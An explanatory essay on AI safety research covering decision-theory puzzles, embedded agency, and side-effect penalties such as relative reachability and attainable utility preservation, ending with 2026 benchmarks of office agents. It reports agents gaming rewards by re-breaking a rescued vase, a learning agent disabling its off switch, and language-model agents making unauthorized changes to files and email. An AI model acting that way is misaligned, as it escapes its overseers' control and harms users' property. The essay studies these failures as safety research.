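Decision theorists often derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, the statistician Leonard Savage gave probabilities to states of the world and utilities to consequences, and treated states and consequences as different kinds of thing. An act attaches a consequence to each state, and the agent has to rank all possible acts. To find out whether she thinks rain is more likely than sun, we can offer her a choice between bets on rain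 and sun with the same prize. This only works if the prize is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker assigned both probability and desirability to propositions such as "it will rain". If two propositions A and B exclude each other, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities (Schwarz, *A note on the scaling of desirability*). An agent who prefers A to B must therefore rank "A or B" between them, a condition on preferences that Bolker (1998) highlighted in his talk *The Logic of Decision*. The agent only has to compare ways the world might turn out, and need not rank every imaginable bet.

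These weaker requirements do not fully determine the probabilities. Suppose Ruth gives a good state and a bad state probabilities of 0.5 each and values of +1 and −1. Sam gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 2/3 and −2. Both value not knowing which state they are in at 0, so both prefer the good state to not knowing, and not knowing to the bad state.

Two states allow very few comparisons, but Ruth and Sam would still rank all events alike however finely the states were divided. Demski multiplied each event's probability P by its value V to get a second number, Q. Both P and Q add up when mutually exclusive events are combined, and the value of any event is Q/P. Sam's Q is the same as Ruth's, and his probability for every event is her P + Q/2. His value is then V/(1 + V/2), which rises whenever V does, so their rankings match. This fails if some event is worth −2 or less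 to Ruth, because Sam's probability for it would no longer be positive. If values had no limit in either direction, no such mixing would work, and preferences would determine the probabilities.

Trazzi took the result as a challenge to agents that use Bayes' rule, but it is one only in a limited sense. Ruth and Sam can both update on new evidence by Bayes' rule and will still agree on every choice. But nobody can tell from those choices whether the agent is Ruth or Sam, who is more hopeful and minds the bad state more. Demski suggested that probability may partly measure how much an agent cares about different possible worlds.

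### The correlation that puzzled the audience

People at the talk were confused about what the transformation does to an agent's own actions. In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right without knowing which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The sensible choice is to go left, because more is at stake in Left World.

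If Ruth gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, her choice of path gives her no evidence about which world she is in. If Sam's probabilities are again P + Q/2, going left raises his probability of Left World from 0.5 to 0.67. When Demski transformed the numbers differently, going left became evidence for Right World. In either case, the path doesn't influence the world, and the traveller still goes left.

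One commenter asked how an action could be correlated with a hidden fact, and suspected the picture was unsuited to decisions. Demski agreed that the correlation was "definitely weird" and had surprised him too, but said it followed from the axioms. Savage's axioms rule it out, which Demski considered cheating. Another commenter asked why anyone should call P a probability if they started only with preferences.

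A third preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived probabilities from consistency among beliefs before bringing in utilities. This seems the strongest answer, because one can check a weather forecaster's probabilities against how often it rains, regardless of what weather anyone wants. But taking this approach means conceding Demski's main point, because the probabilities then come from something other than preferences.

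A commenter later compared the transformation to a standard method in finance, in which traders give bad outcomes extra probability and then price assets as if nobody minded risk. Demski replied that, in retrospect, much of the point was that an agent can have expected values for events without a utility function over complete descriptions of the world, which people find almost impossible to compare. He had already admitted in the post that one drawback is that the agent must have a preference between any two events, including those it cannot affect.

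### Agents inside their world

Demski's second talk was about embedded agents, but Trazzi recorded little more than the topic. The fullest explanation of the subject is "Embedded Agency", a series of posts by Demski and Garrabrant. It came out in the autumn of 2018, after the school, so the talk may have differed from it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent is like someone playing a video game. Observations come in and actions go out through a fixed channel, and nothing in the game can damage the player's brain. Garrabrant called this picture a "leaky abstraction" at a workshop the following January. According to *Technical Workshop Summary* (Krueger, 2019), Garrabrant listed four ways in which real agents differ. They have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same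 kind of parts as everything else.

Trazzi gives one example from the talk, naturalized induction, which is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. The standard ideal learner is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and updates by Bayes' rule. If the true environment is among its hypotheses, its predictions become very good. But no computer can run AIXI, so a world that contained AIXI would not be among the environments it considers. A real agent has a similar problem, because it cannot hold a complete model of a world bigger than itself.

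Bayes' rule can work badly when every hypothesis is false. Suppose a learner starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time, when in fact the coin alternates between heads and tails. After the first head, the learner expects another with probability 0.82, but gets a tail. That returns it to even odds, and the cycle repeats, so the learner never improves no matter how many tosses it sees.

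An embedded agent might instead learn something small and true, such as the laws of physics, and work out only some of the consequences. It would then need sensible degrees of belief about the consequences it hasn't worked out, as a person has about the thousandth digit of a calculation she hasn't finished. Demski and Garrabrant called this logical uncertainty. The agent would also need rougher models of things like tables and chairs, and these models may conflict with the physics it has learned. If its goals refer to something in a rough model and it later abandons that model, it is unclear what it should pursue.

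Reasoning about oneself causes trouble even in trivial decisions. Imagine an agent that can take $5 or $10 and chooses by proving what would follow from each. If it takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because its first half is false. Demski and Garrabrant described a reasonable-looking agent that proves this statement and takes the $5 because of it. Probabilities don't solve the problem, since an agent certain that it will take the $5 gives the alternative a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't be used to work out what follows from an event with probability zero. Forcing the agent to act at random occasionally keeps the probability above zero, but the agent then judges the $10 by what happens when it acts at random, which may be a poor guide to what happens when it chooses deliberately.

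People manage such choices easily, perhaps because they have causal models of the things they can affect, and a machine might learn to do the same without a general theory. The series described a more principled approach called updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. This handles many of the puzzles, but it requires the earlier self to foresee every possible outcome, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

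## Keeping an agent from doing needless damage

Victoria Krakovna lectured on side effects, the needless damage an agent does while carrying out a task. For example, a robot may have to carry a box across a room with a vase on the shortest path. If the reward function covers only the box and the time taken, the robot will walk into the vase. Breaking eggs for an omelette is as irreversible as breaking the vase, but it doesn't count as a side effect because it is necessary to make one.

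The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases. She would then need one for scratching the floor, another for knocking over the lamp, and so on for everything the robot should leave alone. She would probably discover what she had forgotten only after the robot had damaged it. Early AI researchers had a similar difficulty with the frame problem, which is how to specify everything an action does not change. Inverse reward design, covered earlier, makes a robot cautious around unfamiliar things, but it wouldn't protect a vase the designer forgot if that vase was in the room during training.

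Two months before the school, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a general penalty for disruption, in a paper they later revised and renamed *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline, and d measures how far s departs from s′. The weight β has to be large enough that the robot walks around the vase rather than breaking it, but small enough that it still breaks eggs when someone wants an omelette.

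Trazzi recorded three requirements for such a measure. It should penalise effects that the task did not need (necessity), count only what the agent caused and not what would have happened anyway (causation), and penalise irreversible actions (asymmetry). The 2018 paper had a fourth requirement, which Trazzi left out. Irreversible effects should add up, so that an agent that has already broken one vase still has a reason not to break another.

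### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the starting state, which works well if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and her colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. An agent penalized for every departure from that state therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer gets it, which they called interference.

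An inaction baseline avoids the problem by comparing the world with what it would be like if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it happen. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent may continue to be penalized after the rescue because the vase is whole. It can then end the penalty and keep the reward by putting the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior later called offsetting.

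### Relative reachability

The 2018 paper's measure of deviation looks at which states the agent can still reach. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

N is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state y. The original paper used the sum without dividing by N, which only changes the scale of β. Taking the maximum with 0 means the agent is penalized for making states harder to reach but isn't rewarded for making others easier to reach.

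In a simple example, the world has three states. In two of them the vase is whole and the robot is on the left or the right, and in the third the vase is broken. The baseline is the robot on the left with the vase whole, from which all three states are reachable. If the robot moves to the right, it can still reach all three, so the penalty is 0. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach either state with a whole vase. The losses in reachability are then 1, 1 and 0, and the penalty is their average, 2/3.

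This version ignores how long it takes to reach a state, so a robot that broke the vase would receive no penalty if it could glue it back together in a week. The discounted version sets R to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed and γ is slightly below 1. This penalizes damage that takes a long time to repair, but it also penalizes ordinary movement. With γ = 0.9 and every possible change taking one step, the penalty is 0.03 for moving from left to right and 0.63 for breaking the vase.

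### The gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In the Box world, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. The Vase and Sushi worlds are the two conveyor belt worlds described above.

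They compared relative reachability with two simpler penalties. A distance penalty counts how much features such as the position of the box differ from the baseline. A reset penalty depends on how hard it is to get back to the starting state. They reported whether each agent came close to the safe result or ended up with the unsafe one:

| Penalty | Baseline | Box | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
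| Relative reachability | Inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Distance | Inaction | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Distance | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Reset | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

The reset penalty failed in the Box world because the agent ends up on the far side of the box whichever way it pushes. It can never restore the starting position exactly, so it gets the maximum penalty either way and takes the short route. The distance penalty was also the same for both directions. Relative reachability gave a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because the agent can then no longer reach any state where the box is somewhere else. With this penalty, the agent took the safe route for any weight β between 0.05 and 2, so the designers did not have to choose β very precisely.

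The test worlds are tiny, and the team designed two of the three to show faults it already had in mind. The tests are good evidence that the simpler penalties can go wrong, but not that relative reachability would work in a real kitchen.

### What stops the agent from breaking the vase again

As Trazzi wrote, relative reachability solves the problem of the rescued vase in the experiments of June 2018. Trazzi's explanation, that it penalises the agent for making states with a whole vase unreachable, is incorrect. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks anyway, so those states are already unreachable in the baseline and the agent incurs no penalty for breaking it. The agent leaves the vase alone because keeping it whole incurs no penalty either, since the agent can still reach the world with a broken vase from one with a whole vase.

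This depends on leaving out the discount. In the three-state world with γ = 0.9, the agent that rescued the vase is one step away from the broken-vase state, while the baseline is already in it. The agent therefore receives a penalty of 0.03 at every step for as long as the vase is whole. Over 30 steps the penalty adds up to 1 (times β), and the agent will put the vase back if the loss from doing so is smaller. The 2018 paper acknowledged that the discounted measure could fail in this way when episodes were long.

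The revision solved the problem by switching to the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent receives no penalty for standing still and a penalty of 0.63 for breaking it. The lecture's measure could therefore remove the incentive to undo a rescue if it was not discounted, but the discounted measure needed the new baseline to do so.

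### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline as part of a method called attainable utility preservation. It replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. The penalty for action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary function i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method divides this by the total of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the scale of the functions doesn't matter. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine becomes worse at making many products, so it pays a large penalty even if none of the auxiliary functions mentions the machine.

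Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary functions at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their Box world. They took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes together with the ability to achieve others.

The bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. The penalty on gains is meant to keep the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch makes it far more able to pursue every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In a test with a switch, relative reachability failed for this reason, while the full method left the switch alone. Relative reachability also failed the rescue test, where Turner and colleagues used the discounted version with the original inaction baseline.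 However, the full method had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the switch, because it did not look far enough ahead to detect how much it gained by staying on.

### How should an agent do nothing?

Trazzi recorded two open questions from the lecture. One was how to compute the inaction baseline. A gridworld has an action for staying put, but a self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. In the 2018 paper's example, such a car would get no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Staying smoothly in lane would be a better default, but someone would have to specify it for cars and a different one for kitchen robots. Six months after the school, Krakovna (2019) still listed both problems as open in *Measuring side effects*.

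By 2020 Krakovna had also turned against the stepwise baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. A baseline that runs from the beginning, with the door still shut, gives the agent a reason to close it.

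The same paper tried to derive the penalty from the reason people care about side effects, which is that they may want to do something else in the same place later. The agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state. By itself this reward leads to interference, since an agent rewarded for keeping every sushi-related task possible will take the sushi. The paper therefore added an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. If the real agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The real agent therefore loses reward if it needs more steps than the reference agent but gains none by needing fewer. If the customer has eaten the reference agent's sushi, the real agent earns nothing for tasks involving sushi.

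In worlds without chance, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and her co-authors proved that an agent with no task would then do best by following the baseline. Chance makes it harder, because comparing with an average day doesn't capture what the agent should do on each particular day. If a customer comes in on one day in ten, the agent should leave the sushi for her on that day and should not destroy it on the others.

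Going back to a baseline that runs from the beginning also brings back the problem of the agent that breaks the vase it rescued. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Krakovna blamed the reward function, which gave a reward once for the rescue when it should have given one for every moment the vase was whole. (In her first version of that world, the agent had repeatedly put the vase on the belt and taken it off to collect the reward.) Filan objected that such a fix won't work for larger tasks. An AI system that finds a cure for cancer should not try to cancel out the longer lives that follow, and no designer could list all the good consequences in advance. The lecture had already used the cancer example, according to Trazzi's notes.

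Krakovna agreed that she had no good answer. One could reset the baseline each time the agent finishes a task, but she thought this was "a bit hacky". Without a reset, an agent that had worked in a house for years would have to compare the house with how it would be if the agent had never done anything there, a comparison that becomes less relevant over time. She expected any good measure to keep the idea of preserving options, but was much less sure what the baseline would be, or whether a satisfying one existed.

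### Would it work for general AI?

The other open question was how well the approach could work for AGI. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every state with every other, so a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. Attainable utility preservation needs only one value function for each auxiliary goal, and the 2020 paper used a small neural network to estimate how reachable a sample of states was. In a puzzle with three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, the agent with the network caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty. In the interview, Krakovna named SafeLife, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, as the most complex environment in which anyone had tested such a penalty. The results were encouraging, but SafeLife is still a gridworld.

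Researchers would still have to decide what counts as a state even if they had a faster computer. If a state includes the position of every air molecule, an agent can never return to an earlier one. Krakovna wanted the coarsest descriptions that still captured every difference people care about, and hoped agents would learn them while doing household tasks. She had also come to agree with the researcher Rohin Shah that a useful measure probably can't be independent of human values. For example, knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool is harmless unless the water was special, so the agent has to know whether it was.

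This weakens the main argument for the approach, which was that avoiding harm might be easier to specify than everything people want. If the agent has to learn human preferences anyway, it might as well learn from them to avoid side effects. Krakovna replied that a separate penalty would make the reward function easier for people to interpret, though she was not certain. She also worried that a penalty that seemed to work could lead designers to leave out other safeguards. She thought much of the research's value was in clarifying ideas such as interference, even if nobody ever built the penalty into an AGI.

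### Office assistants

Agents built on language models now work with people's files, calendars and email, where they can easily cause side effects. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often such agents change things without permission. In tests of 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks, the agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. They also made them in 12.8% of the runs where they completed the user's request, so checking only for completion would miss this damage. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but still averaged 8.4% on tasks whose traps involved no ambiguity.

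This approach compares what the agent does with what the user authorised, not with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It avoids the problem of the winding road and allows the agent to make large changes if someone asked for them. But somebody has to set the limits of permission for each task, which is practical for 201 test cases but close to the list-making that Krakovna wanted to avoid.

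The safeguards still use the older ideas. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from overseers. Other developers rely on reversibility. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block actions that would be hard to reverse. A widely used standard for connecting models to tools also lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, though an agent can ignore the label. An office assistant can also ask the user before acting, which the gridworld agents could not do. None of the small models trained for *Small agents* learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.
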